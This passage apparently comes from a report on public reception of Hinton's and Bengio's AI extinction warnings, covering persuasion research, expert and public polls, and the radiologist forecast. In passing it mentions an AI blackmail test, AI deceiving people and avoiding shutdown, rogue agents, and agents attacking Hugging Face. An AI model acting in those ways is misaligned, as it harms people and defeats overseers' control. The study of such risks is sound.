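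A scientist could sign this letter without believing in extinction risk, or even in superintelligence. LeCun had blamed the summer's incidents on badly designed sandboxes, and shared standards are an obvious way to improve sandboxes. A public record of failures would also help make AI safer in the way he says jet engines became safer, because engineers could learn from accidents at other companies. But companies have reasons to hide their failures, so the record would be incomplete unless someone could require them to report.

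The Guardian published an interview with Hinton the same day. He said that people were creating "alien beings" and had only a couple of years to adapt. He was also replying to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had dismissed all his predictions. Hinton said he was pointing to a serious risk, and that nobody would board a bus if they heard it had a 10 per cent chance of crashing. The comparison works just as well with 1 per cent, so he doesn't need an exact number. But a passenger can catch another bus, and people who expect AI to cure diseases may see the risk more like that of an operation with a 10 per cent chance of death, which a patient with a failing heart might accept if the alternative was worse.

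In early November Hinton warned of an accident that would be much easier to recover from. Williams (2026), in *By 2027 we could witness a Chernobyl of artificial intelligence*, reported Hinton's view that within a year AI could cause a large accident, such as a temporary blackout of financial systems or power grids. Landymore (2026), in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*, sounded more certain, writing that it was "only a matter of time". Hinton's example was a temporary outage, although the comparison to Chernobyl in both titles suggests mass death.

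This forecast is easier to check than his 10 to 20 per cent estimate, because people will know by November 2027 whether such a blackout has happened. It also partly supports LeCun's view that early failures will do limited damage and teach people how to prevent worse ones. Hinton had told the Guardian in October that there would be no second chance after a takeover. Both views could be right if the blackout comes before any takeover and governments respond to it.

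Hinton had become gloomier about AI as a whole. In 2023 he had told *60 Minutes* that he had no regrets, because of the good AI could do. Now he said it might turn out that people would have been "better off never developing it", as quoted in TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off*. He still thought AI could lead to a wonderful future.

Channel 4 News published Siobhan Kennedy's account of her interview with Hinton, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026), on 20 November. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, and Kennedy wanted to know why investors would buy them when the company's chief executive warned that AI might wipe out humanity. She asked Hinton whether the worst predictions were over the top and whether AI could really exterminate mankind. "I think there is a significant chance of that," he said. He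 added that people could still do a lot to prevent it but were putting too little effort into learning how to "share the planet" with a superintelligent AI.

Kennedy's question was as direct as Silva-Braga's in March 2023, and Hinton's answer was much less guarded than "not inconceivable". But "significant" is nearly as vague, and her article gives no number or date for it. She also asked her readers why they wouldn't listen to a man who had devoted his life to understanding how AI works, a description that also fits LeCun and Ng.

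Hinton told her it was good that Anthropic at least warned of the dangers. He was not convinced by its reason for carrying on, that China might otherwise get there first. He wondered whether it was better to join the most careful company or "just try and slow everything down anyway". In May 2023 he had given the BBC a similar reason for not stopping, saying that China "would just get a big lead".

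## Why the founding scientists were believed, and the challenges to their authority

Kennedy thought Hinton's lifelong study of AI was reason enough to listen to him. Many viewers probably felt the same way about Hinton and Bengio. Both had high source credibility, meaning audiences saw them as expert and honest. Experiments with other speakers help explain why, though they can't show how many people either man persuaded about AI.

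### What makes a warning believable

In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss showed how much a source's reputation can affect persuasion. They gave Yale students identical articles attributed to different sources. For an article on atomic submarines, some students were told the source was Robert Oppenheimer and others that it was Pravda, the Soviet newspaper. Across four topics, the net share of students who moved towards the article's conclusion was about 23 per cent with a credible source and 7 per cent with a doubtful one. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because students remembered the conclusion but no longer connected it with the source. A television viewer might likewise remember that AI could take over but forget whether the idea came from a scientist or a film.

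Reputation seems to count most when a subject feels remote. In 1981 Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman played students a recording that argued for a new exam required for graduation. Students who thought the exam would start the following year responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while those who thought it was ten years away responded mainly to whether the proposal came from a professor's commission or a high-school class. For most viewers, extinction at some unknown date is more like the distant exam, so many may have responded to Hinton's reputation rather than his reasoning.

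Hinton and Bengio had also changed their minds in public. Benjamin Lyons and colleagues tested the effect of such a change in a 2019 paper on Mark Lynas, a British environmentalist who had campaigned against genetically modified crops before coming to support them. People who watched him explain his conversion became more favourable to the crops than people who watched him simply argue for them. This seemed to be because viewers found his arguments stronger, not because they found him more trustworthy. Hinton and Bengio may have benefited in the same way, since both gave reasons for changing their minds. But the change also meant that each had been wrong at least once, either before it or after it.

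In the classic 1966 experiment on statements against the speaker's own interest, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave schoolchildren a newspaper interview about how much power prosecutors should have. The speaker was either a prosecutor or Joe "The Shoulder" Napolitano, a convicted criminal. Napolitano persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker prosecutors, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken found something similar in 1978 with a politician's speech against a polluting company. Students found him more sincere and more convincing when he was speaking to supporters of business than when he was speaking to environmentalists.

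This is a sensible way to judge a speaker. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that some danger is serious. A person who sells protection against it might be 80 per cent likely to warn of it if it is serious and 60 per cent likely if it isn't. That warning should raise the viewer's estimate only to about 13 per cent. A person who would lose by speaking up might be 40 per cent likely to warn of a serious danger and 5 per cent likely to warn of a false one. The second person's warning should count for much more:

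(0.1 × 0.4) ÷ (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 47 per cent

The calculation depends on how much the speaker really has to lose. If the second person were 20 per cent likely to warn of a false danger, the estimate would rise only to 18 per cent. Hinton was 75 and ready to retire when he left Google, and the warnings made him more famous. Bengio had more of his career ahead of him, but governments later funded his safety work. Both men did have to accept that their life's work might do great harm, which is a real loss, though hard to measure.

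Leaving an employer removes one obvious reason to doubt what a speaker says. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent American doctors summaries of trials of invented drugs and varied the stated funder. The odds that a doctor would prescribe a drug were about half as high when a drug company had paid for the trial as when the government's National Institutes of Health had. The doctors marked down well-designed trials along with poor ones, which suggests that people can dismiss good evidence because of who paid for it. This kind of suspicion helped Hinton once he had left Google and probably hurt LeCun and Hassabis.

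Prizes can sway even specialists. In 2022 Jürgen Huber and colleagues published an experiment in which they asked hundreds of researchers to review a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known younger colleague. Among reviewers who saw only Inoua's name, 65 per cent recommended rejection, compared with 48 per cent of those who saw no name and 23 per cent of those who saw only Smith's. The reviewers knew the subject and had the whole paper. Someone watching a 13-minute report on Hinton has far less to go on, so a Nobel Prize may well have a larger effect.

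### Experts instead of accidents

People usually learn to fear a technology after something goes wrong with it. In *The role of experts in the public perception of risk*, Neri and Cozman (2020) found that AI had been an exception. They studied Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018 using the theory of the social amplification of risk, which holds that journalists, campaigners and officials can magnify news of a danger or play it down. Public concern may therefore bear little relation to the number of people hurt. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, for example, caused no immediate deaths but did lasting damage to the industry.

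No such accident had happened with AI. Neri and Cozman found that people on Twitter mostly associated AI risk with existential risk, an idea that became popular after the last quarter of 2014. They attributed this to experts taking public positions, "instead of actual disasters". The date fits Stephen Hawking's BBC interview that December. The fear had therefore spread widely before many people had heard it from anyone who built neural networks, and Hinton and Bengio later gave it the technical authority it had lacked.

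Twitter users are not typical of the public, and someone who mentions extinction in a post may be making fun of the idea. The study also ended four years before ChatGPT was released. After the incidents of 2026, experts were no longer the only source of alarm.

### Trusting the warning but not the profession

Americans trust AI scientists less than they trust climate scientists or scientists in general. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed thousands of people about all three groups between 2023 and 2025. On a five-point scale of trustworthiness, AI scientists scored 2.97, against 3.62 for climate scientists and about 3.6 for scientists in general, according to ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts*. AI scientists received their lowest scores on unintended consequences, with 2.26 in 2024 and 2.33 in 2025, compared with 2.99 for climate scientists.

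The survey's low scores for AI scientists as a group don't rule out that people believed the founders because they were AI scientists. A viewer can distrust the group while trusting a member who criticises it, and anyone who accepted Hinton's warning would have had good reason to give his profession a low score for unintended consequences. The warnings may even have lowered the scores, although the scores were already low when the Center first measured them and barely changed from 2024 to 2025.

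Political ideology explained only 2 to 7 per cent of the variation in people's views of AI scientists, compared with 31 per cent for climate scientists. Hinton and Bengio could therefore reach both Republicans and Democrats, which climate scientists have found much harder.

Between 29 September and 5 October 2025, Bryson Gillette polled 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute about whom they trusted most for guidance on AI safety. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) lists university researchers, international bodies, AI researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists as the most trusted. Bengio is both a university researcher and an AI researcher at a non-profit, and he chairs a report that governments commissioned. Hinton is a university professor and does not work for a company. Hassabis, by contrast, works for a company that sells AI.

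One in five people trusted nobody, rising to 30 per cent among those very concerned about AI's long-term effects and 26 per cent among those who knew most about what AI could do. The most worried people are therefore not always the ones who trust the experts. However, Bryson Gillette counted the claim that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down as knowledge, so someone who thought those reports came from contrived tests could score lower. The Institute also campaigns against superintelligence, which is a reason to check the wording of its questions but not to ignore the results.

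### The radiologists who kept their jobs

Critics' favourite example of Hinton being wrong is a prediction he made at a machine-learning conference in Toronto in 2016. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. As quoted in The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025), he added that it was "just completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years. He allowed that it might take ten. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, remembers that Bengio was also on stage and that nobody objected. Gans found the argument compelling at the time.

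Ten years later the United States had about 10 per cent more radiologists, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average salary had reached $571,000, and employers were advertising 7,469 jobs in May 2026. When Radiology Business published *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*, the Mayo Clinic had a radiology staff of 400, 55 per cent more than in 2016.

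AI did learn to read some scans very well. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, begins with CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But most programs that read scans look for one condition in one type of image. A chest scan may show a broken rib, a lung nodule and a hardened artery. A hospital would need a separate program for each, and someone to decide which to run. Regulators also require new approval when a company retrains a program, and insurers worry that one faulty program could harm patients in many hospitals at once. America's public health insurance pays for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading.

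Hinton had also overlooked most of what radiologists do. Reading scans takes up only about a third of their time, Gans notes, and the rest goes on supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. Suppose a group of hospitals employs 100 radiologists, and AI halves the time they spend reading. Each case now takes five-sixths as long. If the hospitals also have 25 per cent more cases, which is how much radiologists' caseloads grew between 2018 and early 2025, they need more staff than before:

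100 × 1.25 × 5/6 = 104 radiologists

If AI did all the reading, the same hospitals would still need 83. John Mongan, a radiologist and AI expert in San Francisco, says in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy* that the people making these predictions understood computer vision but "didn't really understand radiology".

Following the advice to stop training radiologists would have done more harm than the forecast itself. American hospitals offered 1,208 radiology training places in 2025, and the training takes five or six years. If they had offered none from 2016, the country would now be missing roughly five years of new radiologists, perhaps 5,000 people, on top of the existing shortage.

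In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only the analysis of images, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists*. That is hard to square with his 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, which applied to the whole job. He also said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and that he now expected radiologists and AI to interpret most images together. He could still turn out to be right about the direction. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" now, though AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* disagrees with him.

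### Jensen Huang's attack

In September 2026, Ezra Klein of the New York Times asked Nvidia's Jensen Huang on a podcast about Hinton's estimate of the risk from AI. "That 10 percent chance is not grounded on science," Huang replied, as Scribner (2026) reported in *Enough predictions*. He added that its coming from a scientist "doesn't make it scientific". Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, reports that Huang also called Hinton's warnings irresponsible and cited the advice about radiologists as a failed prediction. Huang also objected that alarm is itself harmful, for instance because it frightens young people away from college.

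Huang was right that the estimate has little science behind it. Hinton had called it a guess himself, and did so again on CNN in August. But Huang also said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong, which is false. Hinton had predicted for decades that neural networks would work, and the network that proved it in 2012 ran on two Nvidia graphics cards. His 2023 forecast about AI's reasoning has held up well, and his 2025 forecast about AI agents was too cautious. He has erred in both directions, so one famous forecast that was too early does not show that he always expects things too soon.

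Huang has an obvious interest, because Nvidia sells the chips on which companies train AI. By the logic of the Napolitano experiment, his reassurance should count for less than the same words from a rival to AI. But some of what he told Klein goes against his interest, and Hinton would agree with nearly all of it. Huang said that if laboratories could not contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down", and he supported independent safety auditors. He also said that Nvidia puts about 80 per cent of its effort into checking its designs, while most AI laboratories put 80 per cent into making their systems more capable.

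Replying in the Guardian that October, Hinton denied having predicted anything specific. He also said that a few years earlier, people had dismissed AI agents that go rogue and learn to talk to each other as science fiction, "and it's all happened", Constantin reported. That is a fair reply to "all of his predictions", but AI agents going rogue is far short of human extinction. If Hinton made no specific forecasts, he can't be faulted for failed ones, but he also can't build up a good record.

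### Building AI and predicting what it will do

The software engineer Bryan Cantrill (2026), in *Fool's Expertise*, thought Huang had missed a better argument. He wrote that Hinton gets things wrong because he makes claims far outside his field, and that Hinton could have avoided the mistake about radiologists by asking what they do all day. Gans is more careful, arguing that Hinton had the expertise to judge whether AI could learn to diagnose from images, but not whether hospitals should stop training doctors, which also depended on law, insurance and how hospitals work.

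The warning about extinction can be divided in the same way. Hinton's and Bengio's expertise in how neural networks learn doesn't cover how easily a suspicious engineer gives in to persuasion, or how fast a health service can contain a new virus. Interviewers could ask people who study those subjects. But nobody has experience of superintelligence. Hinton could have asked a radiologist in 2016, but he, Cantrill and Huang have no equivalent expert to ask now.

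Forecasting is also a separate skill. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of predictions about politics and economics from 284 experts over about two decades. On average they did no better than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. The experts whom journalists consulted most were less accurate than the others, perhaps because confident people with one big idea make good guests. Hinton fit that description much better in 2016, when he called his prediction "completely obvious", than he did later, when he said "we just don't know".

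The Forecasting Research Institute compared the two kinds of skill directly in 2022. It had specialists in various dangers argue for months with "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, but neither group changed the other's views much. The typical AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the typical superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent.

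Nobody can check those answers yet, but the Institute had also asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters expected 2035 and the specialists 2030. It happened in July 2025, so both groups' dates were too late, though the specialists were closer. This supports listening to researchers such as Hinton about what AI will be able to do, but it is much weaker evidence about whether AI would then kill anyone. Even the specialists' estimate of the extinction risk was far below Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent.

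### Do the pioneers speak for their field?

The three researchers who shared a Turing Award disagree with one another, and they can't represent thousands of others in the field. The largest survey to collect probability estimates is a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group, which received answers from 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. The group asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so the answers also cover outcomes in which people survive.

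It also worded the question in three ways and assigned the wordings to respondents at random. The median answer was 5 per cent for disaster from future AI in general, but 10 per cent for disaster through people's inability to control AI. These answers are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause a disaster, so it can't be more likely than disaster from AI in general. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. An interviewer who describes a robot takeover before asking for a number may have the same effect on a guest.

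Wording affected the forecasts of progress even more. As a group, the researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but an even chance of being able to fully automate every occupation only by 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close together because an occupation is a collection of tasks.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* had a much smaller sample, 111 AI experts. They fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a tool people can control and the other as an agent they may be unable to control. Yet 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the term for the idea behind Hinton's argument about subgoals, though more may have known the argument itself.

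A University College London survey seems to show the opposite. The team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Malicious use came first at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and jobs (7.1). About 126 people, or 3.4 per cent, named existential risk.

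| Survey | What it asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Chance that future AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | The same, within 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | The same, through inability to control AI | Median 10%, mean 19% |
| *Why do Experts Disagree*, 2025 | Should technical researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 78% agree |
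| Karanam | What worries you most about AI? | 3.4% name existential risk |

Karanam answers the question in her title with "Our survey suggests not", but the results don't support that. Asking people for their greatest worry shows only what they put first. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent could easily worry more about fake news, which is already here. Alignment and control (4 per cent), advanced AI (2 per cent) and disempowerment (1 per cent) were also counted separately from existential risk. Together the four categories come to about 10 per cent, nearly the same as malicious use, though some answers may have counted in more than one category.

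The surveys' findings are compatible when their questions are compared. Many AI researchers think the danger is real enough to deserve attention, but few think of it first. Hinton's private estimate of more than 50 per cent and Bengio's of 20 per cent are both well above the median of 5 per cent, while LeCun's of 0.01 per cent is far below it. A broadcaster who presents any of the three as representative of AI scientists is misleading viewers.

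Even the median may not represent the field, because only about 15 per cent of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. All three surveys also came before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so they can't show how many researchers have changed their minds since.

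## What the warnings did to public concern

After three years of televised warnings, Americans were about as worried about extinction as they had been at the start. On 3 April 2023, four weeks before Hinton's departure from Google became news, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth". Forty-six per cent were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov asked 1,099 adult citizens almost the same question in spring 2026, the figure was 45 per cent.

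### A fall and a recovery

In November 2023, 43 per cent of the 1,989 adults in a YouGov poll were concerned. A year later, the share was 36 per cent in a YouGov survey of 1,110 adults, reported by the business site MarketingProfs. YouGov (2025) then reported a rise from 37 to 43 per cent between March and June 2025.

| Poll | Very or somewhat concerned | Some of the broadcasts and events since the previous poll |
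|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% | (First poll, nine days after CBS aired its interview with Hinton) |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% | Hinton leaves Google, the extinction statement, the Munk Debate, *60 Minutes* |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 36% | Hinton wins the Nobel Prize |
| March 2025 | 37% | Hinton's estimate of up to 20 per cent on BBC Radio 4 |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 43% | Hinton's tiger cub interview and Hassabis's *60 Minutes* interview on CBS |
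| 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 45% | The superintelligence statement, Hinton on CNN, Bengio on the BBC and ABC |

Public concern did not rise and fall with the warnings. It was slightly lower after the months of 2023 when warnings were most frequent, and it fell most in 2024, the year Hinton won the Nobel Prize.

The three-point fall in 2023 might be an accident of who happened to answer. The usual measure of this kind of error is the square root of p × (1 − p) ÷ n, where p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of people polled:

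April: √(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 20,810) = 0.35 percentage points

November: √(0.43 × 0.57 ÷ 1,989) = 1.11 percentage points

difference between them: √(0.35² + 1.11²) = 1.16 percentage points

If opinion had not changed, chance alone would produce a difference of less than about 2.3 points (1.96 × 1.16) 95 per cent of the time, and the three-point fall is slightly larger than that. But the formula is for a random sample, whereas YouGov polls volunteers and weights their answers to match the population, which adds error. For the 2026 poll, YouGov reports a margin of 3.8 points, where the formula gives 3.0. The same adjustment would widen the margin on the 2023 fall to about 2.9 points, almost as large as the fall itself. Each figure is also the sum of two rounded percentages, so the unrounded fall in the samples could have been from one to five points. The later drop to 36 per cent and the recovery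 to 45 are too large to be explained by sampling error alone.

Changes in the surveys also make the polls harder to compare. The question came last of three in April 2023, but 30th in the published 2026 questionnaire, after questions about job losses, deepfakes, harmful weapons and whether AI would become conscious. Thinking about those dangers first might make extinction seem more plausible, or more remote by comparison. The 2023 polls covered all adults, while those of June 2025 and 2026 covered only citizens. The share of people who were unsure also rose, from 13 per cent in April 2023 to 18 per cent in 2026. Leaving them out gives 53 per cent concerned in 2023 and 54 per cent in 2026, so this change makes little difference. Despite these problems, the series is one of the better ones available. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that long-run,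 comparable data on opinions of AI is rare.

Small changes in wording can also affect poll answers. In February and March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens whether they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41 per cent were. That was four points lower than the figure for AI, though it should have been at least as high because AI is a technology. The gap is small enough to be chance, but it could also be due to the wording or the surrounding questions.

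The rise in 2025 coincided with growing pessimism about AI in general. The share of Americans who expected its effects on society to be negative rose from 34 per cent in December 2024 to 47 per cent in June 2025. Between March and June, the shares who were very concerned about deepfakes and about AI reducing face-to-face contact each rose by five points. Hinton's tiger cub interview aired in the same months, but it is unlikely to have caused the increased concern about face-to-face contact. Whatever made Americans more pessimistic about AI in general may also have made them more worried about extinction.

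Pew Research Center (2026) found in June 2026 that 52 per cent of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, little changed from 50 and 10 per cent a year earlier. All these polls came before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 and the slowdown call in September, so they don't measure reactions to either.

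### The British rise

British polls show a clearer increase. YouGov has asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. Five per cent chose robots or artificial intelligence in 2016, 7 per cent in February 2022 and 17 per cent by 2023. AI was the only cause on the list whose share had risen.

The British and American results may be consistent. The British comparison starts nine months before ChatGPT came out, and the American one starts four months after. Concern could have jumped in both countries before April 2023, too early for the American polls to measure.

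The British question also measures something different, because a person can add AI to a list of likely causes without thinking extinction itself has become more likely. This seems to be what happened, since the share of Britons who expected an extinction event in their lifetime stayed at around 10 per cent. AI was also still well behind nuclear war (55 per cent), climate change (38) and pandemics (29). Americans ranked it similarly in April 2023, when a second poll by YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more people than AI did.

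British opinion changed more on what the government should do. In 2023, 64 per cent thought it should have realistic plans for dealing with threats from robots and AI, up 20 points in a year. About as many wanted plans for volcanic eruptions and tsunamis. People can want a plan for a disaster without expecting it to happen.

### Too many causes at once

None of these polls can isolate the effect of Hinton's and Bengio's warnings. ChatGPT, GPT-4, the pause letter, both men's first interviews and the extinction statement all came between November 2022 and the end of May 2023. The British comparison covers nearly all of that period. Someone who added AI to the list in 2023 may have heard Hinton, read about the letter, or used a chatbot and found it unsettling.

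National polls are also too blunt to detect a single broadcast. About 9.7 million people watched Hinton on *60 Minutes* in October 2023, or roughly 4 per cent of American adults. Suppose the interview made an extra one in ten of them concerned:

0.04 × 10 percentage points = 0.4 percentage points

That would be a large effect for 13 minutes of television, but a poll with a margin of error of two or three points would not detect it. Clips and news reports reached many more people, though often alongside warnings from others.

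Data on Google searches has the same problem. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) shows that searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety released its statement. The peak suggests that the statement caught people's attention, but the data can't separate the effect of Hinton and Bengio from that of the many other signatories. There were very few searches even at the peak, and the British government's AI safety summit that November had little effect on them. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when news spread about the suicide of a 16-year-old Californian who had been confiding in a chatbot.

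The best-timed comparison comes from two polls of American adults by the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023), one in mid-April 2023 and the other on 2 and 3 June. Hinton's first week of interviews, his long conversation on PBS and the extinction statement all came between the two. The share who did not worry at all about AI's negative effects in their daily lives fell from 27 to 24 per cent, and the share who worried "a fair amount" rose from 21 to 24. The researchers calculated a 52 per cent chance that a person picked at random from the June poll was more worried than one picked at random from the April poll, where 50 per cent would mean no difference.

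The first wave of interviews seems to have had little effect on everyday worry about AI. The effect on beliefs is less clear, because a viewer could accept Hinton's argument and still not worry about AI day to day.

### Agreement, worry and priority

The June poll by Rethink Priorities shows that people can agree with the extinction statement without worrying much about AI. Of the 2,407 respondents, who were shown the statement, 59 per cent agreed with it and 26 per cent disagreed. Yet 68 per cent worried about AI in their daily lives "only a little bit" or not at all. The same poll could therefore be quoted as proof of either public alarm or indifference.

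Agreement also depends on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites two other surveys that used the same sentence. Seventy per cent of American voters agreed with it in July 2023, but only about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024.

Respondents in the June poll also estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The average was 26 per cent, but the median was 15 per cent and the most common answer was about 1 per cent, so a headline saying that Americans see a one in four chance of extinction would describe hardly any of them. Five people who answered 1, 1, 15, 33 and 80 per cent, for example, would produce the same three figures.

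The form of the question can have an even larger effect. In the April survey, which offered answers in words, an estimated 66 per cent of Americans thought extinction was "not at all likely". When the researchers asked for a percentage in June, only an estimated 13 per cent would have answered zero. The June question covered the period up to 2100, which may explain some of the difference, but many people apparently use "not at all likely" to mean a small chance.

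Few people who believe the warning treat it as a political priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026. Twenty-seven per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, so only about 2 per cent thought it likely and ranked AI that high.

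It may be unfair to say the rest don't care. They might expect extinction only in the distant future, or doubt that politicians could prevent it. Some may have said "likely" without much thought. A broadcast could persuade a viewer that the danger is real without changing how that viewer votes.

### People who changed their minds after a warning

Experiments avoid the problem of overlapping events by showing people a particular message. Georgiadis (2023), in *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, ran ten surveys of 50 people each for the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to make such risks better known. Participants estimated the chance of AI causing human extinction within a century, read an article or watched a video, and then estimated it again. The average rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. Videos had more effect than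 articles. The videos included a warning from Elon Musk and a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking, but nothing by Hinton or Bengio.

The study had no control group of people who gave two estimates without seeing a warning in between. Some participants may have raised their second answer because they could tell what the researchers hoped to find, or because being asked twice made them think harder. Participants also listed three likely causes of extinction before and after the message, and Georgiadis counted the message as effective for anyone who moved AI up the list. By this measure, messages worked on 40 per cent of people on average. But people who moved AI down counted as "no effect", so even a useless video would have seemed to work on anyone who happened to move AI up.

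Surveys at a Harvard event in March 2026 had similar problems. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised objections. Soares and Kestin reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. People who choose to attend such a talk are unlikely to be typical of the public, and these respondents were not, since their average estimate was already above 50 per cent before the event.

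Responses differed by how much people already knew about the subject. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Ten people are too few to show that expertise makes anyone harder to persuade. But if newcomers are the easiest to persuade, Hinton's first interviews in 2023 probably had more potential to change minds than his later ones, when more viewers had already heard the argument.

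Only one experiment in this group used material about Hinton. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether people think differently about AI when a text describes it in human terms. Among 718 readers, this made little or no difference. To check that reading could change views at all, the researchers gave another 97 people three frightening texts: a paper on catastrophic risks, the New York Times story about Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of its blackmail test. To make sure people had read the texts, they asked nine questions, including one about how Hinton consoled himself about his role in AI.

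Readers became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing could make it safe. The results for confidence in testing were about 37 times more likely if views had changed than if they hadn't (a Bayes factor of about 37). For AI's effect on society, the Bayes factor was over 147,000.

The result for loss of control, which Hinton had emphasized most, was inconclusive. Readers may already have been more worried about it, or the sample may have been too small, and the questions before and after were not identical. Everyone in this group read all three texts, so the blackmail story alone could have caused all the changes in their views.

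### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already doing, a complaint Geoff Bennett put to Hinton in May 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public discusses risk, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". This criticism assumes that people have a limited capacity for worry, so more concern about one danger means less about another.

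In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about existential risk draw attention away from AI's present harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They had ChatGPT rewrite real news headlines and their opening lines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style consistent across topics. One group saw five headlines about existential risk, another five about present harms, and a third five about benefits. A control group saw none. All four groups then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, or how serious they would be.

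In two of the experiments, the headlines about existential risk modestly raised ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. Unlike the before-and-after tests, these experiments had a control group, so they are good evidence that the headlines caused the increase.

Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that warnings of extinction distracted people from AI's present harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction also rated AI slightly more capable of causing present harms. In the second, they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which gave the critics some support. But Hoes and Gilardi had planned to test 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with a 5 per cent risk of a false positive on each, they could expect three or four even if the headlines had no effect. After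 they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed statistical significance, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. Every group still considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

The experiments showed people five headlines, far less than they would see in years of news, and measured only what they thought immediately afterwards. Hoes was suitably cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, concluding only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

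Critics also charge that the warnings distract institutions, whose budgets and time are limited even if a reader's concern is not. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Airtime is also limited. Hinton spent nearly all of his May 2023 CNN interview on takeover by AI. Viewers may have stayed just as worried about their jobs, but they learned nothing about them from the interview.

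### What moves people to act

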